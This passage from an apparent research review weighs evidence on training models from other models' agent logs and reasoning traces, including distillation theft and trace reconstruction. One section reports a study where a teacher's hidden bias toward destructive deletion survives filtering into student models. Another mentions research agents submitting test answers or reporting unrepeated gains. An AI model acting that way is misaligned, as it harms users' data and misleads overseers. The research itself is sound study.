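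The experiments on filtering are more directly useful to someone who has many logs. Training only on runs that beat the baseline worked better overall than training on all runs. It gave a better score on nine of the 13 MLGym tasks, although two of those nine scores were perfect accuracies in image classification. The filter removed only whole runs and kept the failed attempts inside successful ones, so the result does not mean that failed experiments are useless as training data.

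About 35% of GPT-5's runs exceeded the limit of 32,768 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter student did better when Cai and colleagues discarded these runs than when they cut them to fit, even though discarding them left fewer examples. A run that is cut short leaves out the result the earlier steps were leading to. The training tasks were short, with instructions to keep each one under 30 minutes of computing, so a company's internal runs would exceed a token limit like this one far more often.

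The student also seems to need a minimum size to benefit from training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an older model with 3 billion parameters, produced valid results on six MLGym tasks before training and seven after. One of the seven was an accuracy of 0.0996 on CIFAR-10, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

### How close the students came to GPT-5

A rival would most want to know what share of the gap between student and teacher the training closed. Cai and colleagues' results do not give a reliable figure, because they publish GPT-5's scores only as charts and AUPs from different comparisons cannot be combined.

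In some ways, the study's conditions also made training easier than it would be with stolen logs. The researchers chose the tasks, could sample each one hundreds of times and had a scoring program for every run. A thief would get logs of whatever the victim's agents were doing. Many of these would record one long attempt at a problem that nobody had reduced to a single score. However, the student models were very small by 2026 standards, and a serious rival would start with a much better model.

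### A larger gain from fewer runs

Du and colleagues, from East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained a stronger student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on harder work. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. They tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. The agent has up to 12 hours, 3,000 steps and one powerful graphics processor for each competition. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its final submission ranks high enough against those of the original human competitors.

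The training runs came mainly from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It worked on other Kaggle competitions, and Du and colleagues removed any that overlapped with the test. GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also worked on tasks in subjects such as biology and materials science, based on papers in *Nature* and related journals. After filtering, 636 runs remained, 412 on machine learning competitions and 224 on scientific problems.

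Du and colleagues dropped a competition run if even its best submission ranked too low on the original leaderboard. They also cut off the end of a run if its results had clearly got worse. Suppose an agent's four submissions beat 50%, 80%, 60% and 60% of the human competitors. The last two are on average 25% worse than the best one, which is more than the permitted 5%, so the training example stops soon after the second submission. The student still trains on the mistakes and repairs that led up to the best result. A thief could do something similar with any log that records a score after each experiment.

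Du and colleagues trained the student in stages and measured the share of competitions in which it won a medal, averaging three evaluations each time:

| Stage | Medal rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% | 5.5 |
| After fine-tuning on general coding and tool-use runs | 47.0% | 1.5 |
| After fine-tuning on the 636 research runs | 62.1% | 1.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 2.6 |

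The research runs added 15 percentage points, or about three more medals in 22 competitions. That gain is much larger than the variation between evaluations, but the standard errors do not account for variation between training runs. The first stage used runs that another Chinese company, StepFun, had collected from ordinary coding and tool-use work. That stage's gain of nine points is less certain because the untrained model's results varied so much.

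Unlike Cai and colleagues, Du and colleagues report enough to estimate roughly how far the student remained behind its teacher. The two fine-tuning stages raised the share of competitions in which the student won medals from 37.9% to 62.1%. GLM-5.3, the successor to the main teacher, GLM-5.2, won medals in 72.7% with the same harness, so the student closed about 70% of its initial gap with GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 is weaker than its successor, the student came even closer to its main teacher. However, GLM-5.3 was evaluated only once, so a different result in one or two competitions would change the estimate noticeably.

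Reinforcement learning then raised the student to the level of GLM-5.3, but it requires working competitions as well as logs. Some older systems, such as ML-Agent, also combined example runs with reinforcement learning.

The number of runs is small. Even if all 636 had lasted the full 12 hours, they would total 954 agent-workdays of eight hours. OpenAI's November figures average 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and at that rate about 170 researchers would generate as much agent activity in a day. Du and colleagues do not report how many runs they discarded, and a company's internal runs would probably need heavier filtering, but a thief would probably still have enough to train on.

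It is less clear how far the result applies to a rival close to the frontier. The student began with about half the medal rate of GLM-5.3, so it had plenty to learn from a better model. Neither study trained a student that was already nearly as good as its teacher, though an AI company has most reason to worry about competitors in that position.

### Skill beyond Kaggle

The training and test competitions were different, but Kaggle competitions have a lot in common, so a student could win more medals by remembering which pretrained models usually do well on photographs, or how competitors typically combine predictions. Du and colleagues also ran several tests further from the training data. For most of these, they report results only for the final model, after reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much the teacher's runs contributed.

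The final model kept most of its advantage when Claude Code replaced the researchers' own harness, winning medals in 69.7% of competitions, against 42.4% for the untrained model. In a single evaluation on ten tasks based on published scientific papers, it beat the published result by more than 10% on five. GLM-5.3 also did so on five, and the untrained model on none. In another test, the agents had to improve one component of a machine learning method, such as a rule for compressing a trained model. The average score over 12 such tasks rose from 0.322 to 0.425, with ten improvements, one tie and one decline.

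One test does isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Each agent had to write a short program that used a fixed, much weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano, to solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The program could query the model up to ten times per problem, and it could vary the wording, check the answers or take a vote among them. Each agent developed its program on the 2025 problems, and Du and colleagues tested it on those from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

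The starting program solved 20.0% of the test problems. The untrained student's program solved 23.3%, less than the 24.8% from asking five times and taking the most common answer. After fine-tuning, the student wrote a program that solved 38.1% and used fewer calls than the untrained student's program. GLM-5.3's program solved 48.1%, so fine-tuning closed about 60% of the gap between the untrained student and GLM-5.3. Each agent contributed only one program, and luck could account for part of the difference. Still, this is the best evidence in the two studies that a student can learn some general skill at improving things by experiment from another model's runs, because the task has little to do with predicting house prices or classifying photographs, and knowing Kaggle recipes would not have helped much.

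The fine-tuned student may still have been worse at sustaining progress over a long run. In a competition to identify birds from sound recordings, the student raised its score from 0.60 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The version trained with reinforcement learning started slightly lower, at 0.58, but reached 0.964. It replaced its first approach with a stronger kind of audio model, switched to an even stronger kind, and then refined the training schedule. Du and colleagues chose this competition as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

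## Transfer of other agent skills, and of unwanted behaviour

Public collections of machine learning research runs are rare, so most of the evidence on learning from another model's logs comes from agents that do narrower jobs that are also part of research, such as searching the web or writing code. In these studies, student models usually learn the teacher's working routine, but they improve less, and less reliably, on hard problems. In one experiment, the student also learned a fault that the trainers had tried to remove from the data.

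### Searching for information

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find scattered facts and combine them, the part of research closest to a literature search. Their software started from little-known people, organisations and things, followed the links between them, and wrote questions that left out the most obvious clues. Proprietary models, which the paper does not name, then answered the questions using tools for searching, reading web pages and running code. Zhou and colleagues removed runs with tool errors, broken formatting, wrong answers or poor overall quality, and kept 33,000.

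They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these runs. In a second stage, the student attempted each task several times, another model graded the attempts, and *direct preference optimisation* trained the student to give the better attempts a higher probability than the worse ones. A thief could do the first stage with logs alone, but would also need tasks and working tools for the second. Web search is easy to buy.

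The paper's subtitle says that online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from fresh attempts on the live web, "is not all you need". The results only partly support this. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult search questions in Chinese, the student scored 24.2% after imitation and 26.6% after the second stage. WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and was trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%, so the student beat it only after the second stage. WebExplorer-8B, which is the student's size and was also trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 31.8%. WebExplorer-8B matched or beat the imitation-only student on five of six benchmarks, and after the student's second stage each model led on three.

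The best agents with about 30 billion parameters did far better. WebSailor-v2 scored 28.3% on the same questions after supervised fine-tuning and 44.1% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning barely changed the score of another agent, DeepDive-9B (15.7% before, 15.1% after). Imitation can therefore bring a small model to about the same score as some reinforcement learning does, but a good reinforcement learning run reaches a much higher one.

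A student trained on 2,000 runs scored 19.7%, and about sixteen times as much data raised the score by only 4.5 points, to 24.2%. The main comparison has no score for the untrained Qwen3-8B, so it is hard to tell how much of the 24.2% came from the logs. The student also needed a long context window. It answered 3.5% of the questions with a window of 16,000 tokens and 30.0% with 128,000.

Zhou and colleagues point out that their data covers web search rather than scientific literature. Every question in it also has one correct answer, whereas a researcher reading about a new problem has to judge which papers matter and has no answer to check against.

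### Writing and running scientific code

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, studied a different part of the work, which is inferring from examples how a computation behaves and writing code that reproduces it. The agent receives some inputs and outputs of a scientific program it cannot see and writes its own version, which software tests on hidden inputs. In one task, the example is a box with a snap-on lid that is 16 mm high, and the hidden test asks for one of 21 mm. Returning the example's shape fails, so the agent has to work out how the shape depends on the height.

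The teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 22.8% of 3,000 such tasks on the first attempt. Li and colleagues kept only runs whose final program passed every hidden test, which left 1,422 different runs after cleaning. They sampled repeatedly from these to make a training set of 3,000 entries, so each run appeared about twice on average. The student was Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from the same family.

The table gives its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of 89 command-line tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to test masking. Each score is an average over three training runs, or over three evaluations for the untrained model.

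| Training data | Different runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.94% |
| Failed runs on the scientific tasks | not stated | 46.82% |
| Runs on ordinary command-line tasks | not stated | 49.06% |
| Successful scientific runs, repeated | 250 | 48.31% |
| Successful scientific runs, repeated | 838 | 50.56% |
| Successful scientific runs, each used once | 1,422 | 48.69% |
| Successful scientific runs, repeated | 1,422 | 53.56% |

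In the best result, the trained student solved about five more tasks than the untrained model. All three training runs behind that result beat the untrained model's best evaluation, so the gain is probably real. An older student, Qwen3.5-27B, also improved, from 41.57% to 47.57%.

The student that imitated failed runs solved about one task fewer than the untrained model. This is within the usual variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the student learned nothing useful from the failed runs than that they harmed it. Many of them were poor examples. Li and colleagues checked 2,781 of the teacher's attempts and found that 1,591 ended with a program that gave identical outputs for different inputs, so a student that imitates such a run learns to stop before it has found the rule.

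This result, like Cai and colleagues' filtering result, applies to whole runs, not to failed experiments within successful runs. Trainers can also use failed runs for purposes other than imitation.

The experiments on repetition suggest that a thief with a small log can benefit from training on it more than once. One pass over the 1,422 runs gained less than a point, while about two passes gained more than five. But a training set of only 750 entries, drawn from the same runs, scored 50.19%, which is better than one pass over all of them, so differences of a point or two mean little here. The benefit of variety is somewhat clearer, because the score rose at each step from 250 different successful runs to 1,422, with each set repeated to give the same amount of teacher text.

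Li and colleagues also tested the student on 20 of the 46 software families that were missing from its training data because the teacher had never succeeded with them. On 46 test tasks from these 20 families, the student's success rate rose from 1.45% to 4.35%, or from less than one task to two. This is some evidence of general skill, but it rests on very few solved tasks.

The student probably had not overtaken the teacher, even though all 46 tasks came from a set of 100 that the teacher had failed three times. With more time and more steps, the teacher solved 3% of the 100, and the student averaged 3.3%.

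### The choice of teacher and tasks

A thief cannot choose what the victim's agents worked on, and experiments with ordinary coding logs suggest that this is a serious disadvantage. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of coding and command-line tasks by training Qwen3-8B on up to 10,000 runs from each. The model solved 32% of a 100-task sample of real software issues after training on the best source, and none after training on the worst.

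They then trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 100,000 runs from the best sources. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. They had set five of these benchmarks aside until they finished designing the training data, so the result is good evidence that imitation helps beyond the tasks in the logs. The gains varied widely. Scores rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on healthcare tasks and from 9.3% to 44.0% on finance tasks, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a coding test in several programming languages. The untrained model could barely do the healthcare and finance tasks, so much of that improvement may come from learning to operate the tools.

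A rival can't assume that the best agent's logs make the best training data. Raoof and colleagues had five models work on the same mix of tasks and trained a student on each model's runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks itself but was the worst teacher. Its student solved only 3.75% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.61% for the student of GLM-4.7. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers. If so, stolen internal logs might not have the same weakness.

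Extra runs of the same tasks also stopped helping between 31,600 and 100,000 runs. Rewriting some tasks to add variety restored the improvement. An AI company's agents may spend weeks on variations of one training problem, and a student would probably learn less from thousands of logs of that work than from the same number of logs of more varied tasks.

### What small students learn and where they get stuck

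An earlier result suggested that even tiny models can learn to work as agents. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) trained students to look up facts and calculate with code, which are small but constant parts of research. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared students that imitated the teacher's agent runs with students that imitated only its written reasoning, and averaged the scores over eight tests.

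On this measure, agents with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 21.9%, 30.5% and 36.6%. Models one size larger, trained on reasoning alone, scored 21.2%, 27.7% and 33.5%. Two additions helped the agents. At each step they wrote eight candidate actions, discarded any that crashed, and chose the one with the most common result. Kang and colleagues had also prompted the teacher to begin each run with a more careful first thought. Without these additions, the smallest agent scored 19.2%, below the larger model, and the other two barely matched theirs.

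Access to tools also explains part of the advantage, because a model can look up facts instead of remembering them and run code instead of doing the arithmetic itself. When Kang and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the reasoning-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 24.6% and beat the smallest agent. They say that the method does not directly improve a small model's core reasoning.

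In later, harder tests of the same approach, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained eight student models on successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*). On the kinds of question in the training data, a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters improved from 55.3% to 74.2%, closing about three quarters of its gap with the teacher. On other question sets, it improved from 41.9% to 54.1%, closing about half the gap. On the hardest mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly, from 14.6% to 12.6%, while GPT-4.1 scored 60.0%.

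The students also tended to get stuck, repeating a search or calculation that had already failed. Cao and colleagues measured this by comparing each step with all the earlier ones:

Sᵢ = max over j < i of sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the reasoning and action at step i, and sim measures how much two texts overlap, from 0 to 1. A student that rewords the same search query scores near 1, even if it made the original query several steps ago. The students' scores came close to 0.9 in places, well above the teacher's. The gap was wider for smaller students and in longer runs, and it appeared even on the tasks the students had trained on.

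Imitation may reduce looping but still leave the student more prone to it than the teacher. That would make this finding consistent with the results of Cai and colleagues, whose fine-tuned students mostly escaped the loops that had trapped the untrained models. Cao and colleagues stopped every run after ten turns, and a research agent works for much longer, so it has more opportunity to get stuck.

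Giving the student shorter and less repetitive examples made almost no difference. A further round of training helped more. The student attempted the training tasks itself and was then trained to make the teacher's run more probable relative to its own. This training was stronger if the student had repeated itself more than the teacher or had got the wrong answer. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 74.2% to 78.0% on familiar kinds of question and from 54.1% to 58.4% on unfamiliar ones. But like reinforcement learning, this method requires working environments as well as logs.

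### Faults that survive cleaning

Logs also record a teacher model's unwanted behaviour. Trainers can remove the examples they notice, but in some experiments a student model has acquired a trait from data with no visible sign of it, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and train a second copy of the original model on the rest. The student can end up preferring owls too.

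In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether this happens with agents. They trained the teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks in which the right answer was to delete something, such as a spam account. This gave it a strong bias towards deletion. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or recording test results. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 patterns, including "delet", "purg" and "wipe". Between 64 and 245 plans passed the filter in each of three runs with different random seeds.

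The student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, trained only on the surviving plans. Its instructions listed the destructive tools, but its training data contained no examples of their use. Dang and colleagues then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder step like archiving it.

They also trained a control student, whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. In one test, the models only wrote a plan. In another, software carried out their actions, and the models could investigate before acting.

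| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, actions carried out | Runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control matters because training on terse plans can itself make a model act hastily. A second control student, whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of the plan-only trials. When the models could investigate, both controls' rates of destructive first choices were within two percentage points of the untrained model's, while the rate for the biased teacher's student was still more than 20 points higher than the untrained model's.

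Dang and colleagues had another language model check the surviving plans for any hint of destruction, and it removed one of the 1,200. Students trained on the rest still made destructive choices 41.8% of the time.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The three students behind the 35.5% average scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An earlier abstract of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported a deletion rate of 100%, against 5% for the untrained model, but from only 20 tasks. The revised figures are much more reliable. The effect also appeared in larger Qwen2.5 models, at 33.1% against 3.8% with 14 billion parameters and 22.8% against 6.6% with 32 billion.

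Other conditions weakened or removed the effect. When the teacher had learned to delete only after a certain trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the habit, although that teacher's bias was also weaker. When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always obeyed. A more realistic command-line test looked at a different bias, towards giving every user full access to a file. The student showed this bias first on two of 26 tasks and the untrained model on none, which is too few to mean much. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle and finds that its strength varies widely between traits.

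For a thief, the most important condition is whether the student and the teacher started as the same model. In the earlier work on text, the effect appeared mainly when they had. Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans, and its rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. But one of the three training runs ended far below the untrained model, so this is weak evidence that the effect transfers between different models. A rival would normally train its own base model, which should reduce the risk.

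Nobody has established how the bias gets through. The filter may be partly responsible, because it removed all of the biased teacher's plans for some prompts, and the pattern of missing plans could carry information. But in the experiments with larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the bias still transferred. Another explanation is that imitation moves the student's parameters closer to the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviour that doesn't appear in the training text. If so, paraphrasing the logs might not help much either. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites evidence that the effect can survive rewriting when the teacher and student are the same model.

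The experiment also differs greatly from training on research logs. The surviving plans averaged about 11 words, and Dang and colleagues had created the bias on purpose. In a research agent, the faults that matter are ones like submitting the test answers or reporting a gain without repeating the experiment. If these are visible in the logs, a student can pick them up through ordinary imitation, which may explain the suspiciously perfect scores of Cai and colleagues' students. The deletion experiment suggests that removing the visible cases may not prevent the faults from transferring.

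A rival would therefore have to test its student's behaviour as well as read the data. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student in ambiguous situations. The rival could test the student, but if the logs came from an unreleased model, it could not test the teacher and might not know which faults to look for.

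## How much the private reasoning in a log adds

A company's internal logs may contain its agents' full reasoning traces, short summaries of them, or only the actions and results. In the closest public test, student models trained on actions alone improved about half as much as those trained on full traces, or more, and models trained on actions plus short summaries did at least as well as those trained on full traces. But OpenAI has reported that full traces beat summaries in coding and security work.

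### One step in three forms

In an invented example, an agent in the style of Karpathy's program raises the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.982 to 0.985. The table shows how three different logs might record the agent's next step.

| What the log keeps | The recorded step |
|---|---|
| Full trace | "Worse, but this run was ahead of the old one for three minutes and only then fell behind. So the higher rate probably helps early and hurts late. I could go back to the old rate, but I'd lose the early gain. A bigger batch might steady it, but then I'd get fewer steps in five minutes. I'll keep the rate and start lowering it sooner." Then the edit and a new run. |
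| Summary | "The higher rate helped early but hurt late, so I'll start lowering it sooner." Then the edit and a new run. |
| Actions only | An edit that starts lowering the learning rate 50% of the way through training instead of 80%. Then a new run. |

All three logs contain the output of the training runs. Only the full trace mentions the bigger batch, which the agent considered and rejected without trying. The summary keeps the agent's reading of the result but not the alternatives it considered. A student that sees only the actions could still work out why the agent made the edit, because the training output shows when the run fell behind. But it could instead learn a cruder rule, such as changing the schedule after every bad score.

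Without the reasoning, the imitation objective becomes

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

so the student has to predict each action directly from the earlier actions and results. Suppose that after a bad score like this one, the teacher blames the schedule 70% of the time and edits it, and otherwise blames chance and repeats the run with a new random seed. If nothing in the results indicates which explanation the teacher will choose, the best the student can do is give the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Full traces do not remove this uncertainty, because the student then has to predict which explanation the teacher will write. But they do teach it which action follows from which explanation.

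A trace is not always an accurate record of why an agent acted. If an agent writes one reason and acts on another, the student learns the written one.

### Reasoning as training data since DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that showed users its full reasoning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 curated examples, without reinforcement learning. These distilled models became the standard example of models learning to reason by imitation alone.

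In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested R1 and one of its distilled students, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the student scored 81.4% and R1 scored 91.6%. The student was much further behind on JEEBench, which has harder problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics (32.6% against 87.1%), and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench (27.6% against 74.9%). The student had not acquired all of R1's ability, and how much it gained is hard to judge without its scores before training.

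DeepSeek trained its student models on reasoning and answers together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov compared the two with a different student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on R1's work on 10,000 problems. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, and another model condensed them into summaries of about 430 tokens.

| Training data from R1 | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
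|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Answers and full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training on answers alone made the student worse on all three tests, and adding summaries helped very little. The student probably used to write out its working, and learned from R1's short answers to skip it. Full traces raised the JEEBench score by 15 points but the MATH500 score by only one. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained 17.5 points on MATH500 from full traces, but its programming score fell with every kind of training data.

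On mathematics problems like these, nearly all the value was in the reasoning, because the answer doesn't show the steps that led to it. An agent, however, carries out many of its steps as actions, so a log without reasoning still records which file the agent opened, which test it ran and what it changed after the test failed.

### The same agent runs with and without reasoning

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, compared all three forms of training data on the same agent runs: actions with the full reasoning, actions alone, and actions with a summary of at most two sentences before each. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, worked on real software issues and on tasks from AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday applications for a user. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller or older Qwen3 models as students on 270 AppWorld runs or 250 software runs, then tested them on new tasks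 of the same kind. The students were already reasoning models, and in the tests they reasoned before each action whichever form they had trained on.

| Student and test | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, AppWorld | 7.3% | 17.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| 32 billion, AppWorld | 11.5% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| 4 billion, software issues | 2.7% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
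| 32 billion, software issues | 5.8% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 21.1% |

Each trained student's score is an average over three training runs. Training on full traces clearly beat training on actions alone for the smaller student on AppWorld and for the larger one on software issues. In the other two cases, the difference was less than three points. Students trained on summaries had the highest average in every case, but their lead over students trained on full traces was statistically significant only for the smaller student on software issues.

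Kopiczko and colleagues explain that the students could learn from actions alone because they could already reason well about a single problem and mainly lacked the ability to carry out a long task. The students learned what to do from the actions and supplied their own reasoning. A student that could not already reason would probably learn less from actions alone.

Training on full traces also largely replaced the smaller student's way of reasoning with the teacher's, which is a drawback if the student's own way suits it better. Before training, the student's reasoning on AppWorld had a median length of 541 tokens per step. After training on full traces, the median was 70, close to the teacher's 66, and the student began 85% of its early reasoning passages with the teacher's stock opening, "The user". The student trained on actions kept its own phrasing and had a median of 219 tokens.

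Full-trace training also did some damage to other skills, lowering the smaller student's score on AIME mathematics problems from 74.7% to 68.9%. Kopiczko and colleagues prevented most of this drop by adding a penalty that kept the student close to its original predictions on mathematics and chat. With the penalty, the score was 74.2%. They used the penalty in all the main comparisons.

The full-trace students' scores on AppWorld may understate what they had learned, because they might have finished more tasks with a larger token allowance. The smaller student used up its allowance in 20% of runs and the larger one in 35%, compared with at most 10% for the other trained students.

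### Format and teacher can matter more

Small changes in data format affected the scores as much as the reasoning did. In the main experiment, each summary came after an empty reasoning section. When Kopiczko and colleagues put the same summaries inside that section, the smaller student's score on AppWorld fell from 34.5% to 23.4%. Full traces gave 29.2%, which suggests that a summary is useful beside the action but can't replace the reasoning itself well.

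They had also removed the ordinary sentences the teacher wrote around its actions, such as announcements of what it would do next. With those sentences left in, the student trained without reasoning scored 4.6%, worse than before training. A thief who didn't remove them could therefore conclude that an actions-only log was worthless.

The choice of teacher also mattered. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the AppWorld experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which solves 89.3% of the test tasks, compared with 60.7% for the Qwen teacher. OpenAI provides only summaries of Luna's reasoning, so the students trained on its actions either alone or with those summaries. The experiment used 270 runs from each teacher.

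| Training data for AppWorld | 4 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher, full traces | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, actions only | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, actions and summaries | 48.2% | 59.1% |

Both students did better when trained on the stronger teacher's actions alone than on the weaker teacher's logs with complete reasoning. A rival would face roughly this choice, because anyone can run an open model and keep all its reasoning. A rival can't get a better agent's work that way, and most of what is useful in that work seems to be in the actions. With summaries, the larger student nearly matched the Qwen teacher.

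On software issues, training on actions from GPT-5.6 Luna raised the smaller student's score to 18.0% and the larger one's to 27.8%. Summaries raised the scores to 27.8% and 35.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna itself solved 88.2% of the issues. These students trained on 2,970 successful runs, far more than the Qwen teacher's students had. Each score comes from a single training run.

Raoof and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst of five teachers. Its hidden reasoning could explain this, but these results suggest that the format could too. The smaller student scored 5.6% on AppWorld when the actions-only data included GPT-5.6 Luna's ordinary sentences, compared with 35.1% without them.

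Another experiment found a clearer benefit from reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a web agent's runs completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but only 33.6% when the teacher's written reasoning was left out of the training data. The reasoning passages averaged about 1,000 characters. Cutting them off at 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0%, and cutting them off at 250 lowered it to 26.8%, both worse than leaving the reasoning out, probably because the student learned to stop mid-thought. If a company's logging software shortens long entries, a thief might do better to delete the truncated reasoning than to train on it.

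### OpenAI's result on exact traces

OpenAI reported its own comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, giving some the teacher's exact reasoning traces and others high-level summaries. After supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, the students with exact traces did better.

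O'Shei's account gives no scores, so the advantage could be anything from slight to decisive. It also doesn't identify the models or give the number of examples the students had, the length of the summaries or the amount of reinforcement learning that followed. The comparison was between traces and summaries, so it doesn't show how much a student would learn from actions alone.

This seems to contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, whose students did at least as well with summaries, but both results could be right. The Qwen teacher wrote very little reasoning, averaging 124 tokens per step on AppWorld and 81 on software issues, and the summaries averaged 26 and 20. A two-sentence summary can keep most of what matters in a short paragraph. Finding a security flaw may take thousands of tokens of reasoning between actions, and a high-level summary would leave out much more of it. The position of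 the summaries could also explain the difference, because full traces beat summaries in Kopiczko and colleagues' tests when the summaries were placed where the reasoning had been.

OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because it supports the company's decision to hide reasoning from customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. OpenAI's interest is a reason to want the scores, but not to dismiss the finding, which agrees with the mathematics results and the web-agent experiment.

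Two figures that companies have published about their defences measure how much material gets out, not how much a student model learns from it. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's success rate in its own attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

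### Rebuilding reasoning that is missing

A rival whose data lacked reasoning could try to reconstruct it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov studied this method, called *trace inversion*, in which a helper model writes a plausible reasoning trace to go with another model's answers and any summaries. In the March 2026 version of their paper, a student model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.8% on MATH500 after training on answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and 77.6% after training on rebuilt traces. On JEEBench the scores were 11.7% and 42.3%.

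Most of the 20.8-point difference on MATH500 comes from the harm done by training on answers and summaries. The same student scores 71.2% with no training, according to the current version of the paper. Training on answers and summaries lowered that score by about 14 points, while training on rebuilt traces raised it by about six.

In the current version the teacher is GPT-5.4 mini, and the contrast is even larger. Training on answers and summaries reduced the student's MATH500 score to 19.8%, while training on rebuilt traces raised it to 76.0%. But the helper had learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini. Training the student directly on R1's traces gave 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, the same JEEBench score as training on the rebuilt traces. Much of what the student learned may therefore have come from R1 rather than from GPT-5.4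 mini, whose reasoning was supposedly stolen.

The results with a weaker helper are better evidence that reconstruction recovers something from the teacher. This helper had learned from the traces of a small model distilled from R1. Training the 7-billion-parameter student directly on those traces lowered its JEEBench score to 19.7%. Training it on traces that the helper rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries raised the score to 31.6%, so GPT-5.4 mini's output must have contributed.

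R1's real traces are public, which allows a more exact test. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov hid them and had the weaker helper rebuild them. On JEEBench, the student scored 24.0% with answers and summaries, 36.3% with the rebuilt traces and 43.7% with the real ones. The rebuilt traces therefore gave about 60% of the improvement over answers and summaries that the real ones gave. On MATH500, the rebuilt and real traces led to similar scores, 71.8% and 72.2%, but neither was much better than no training.

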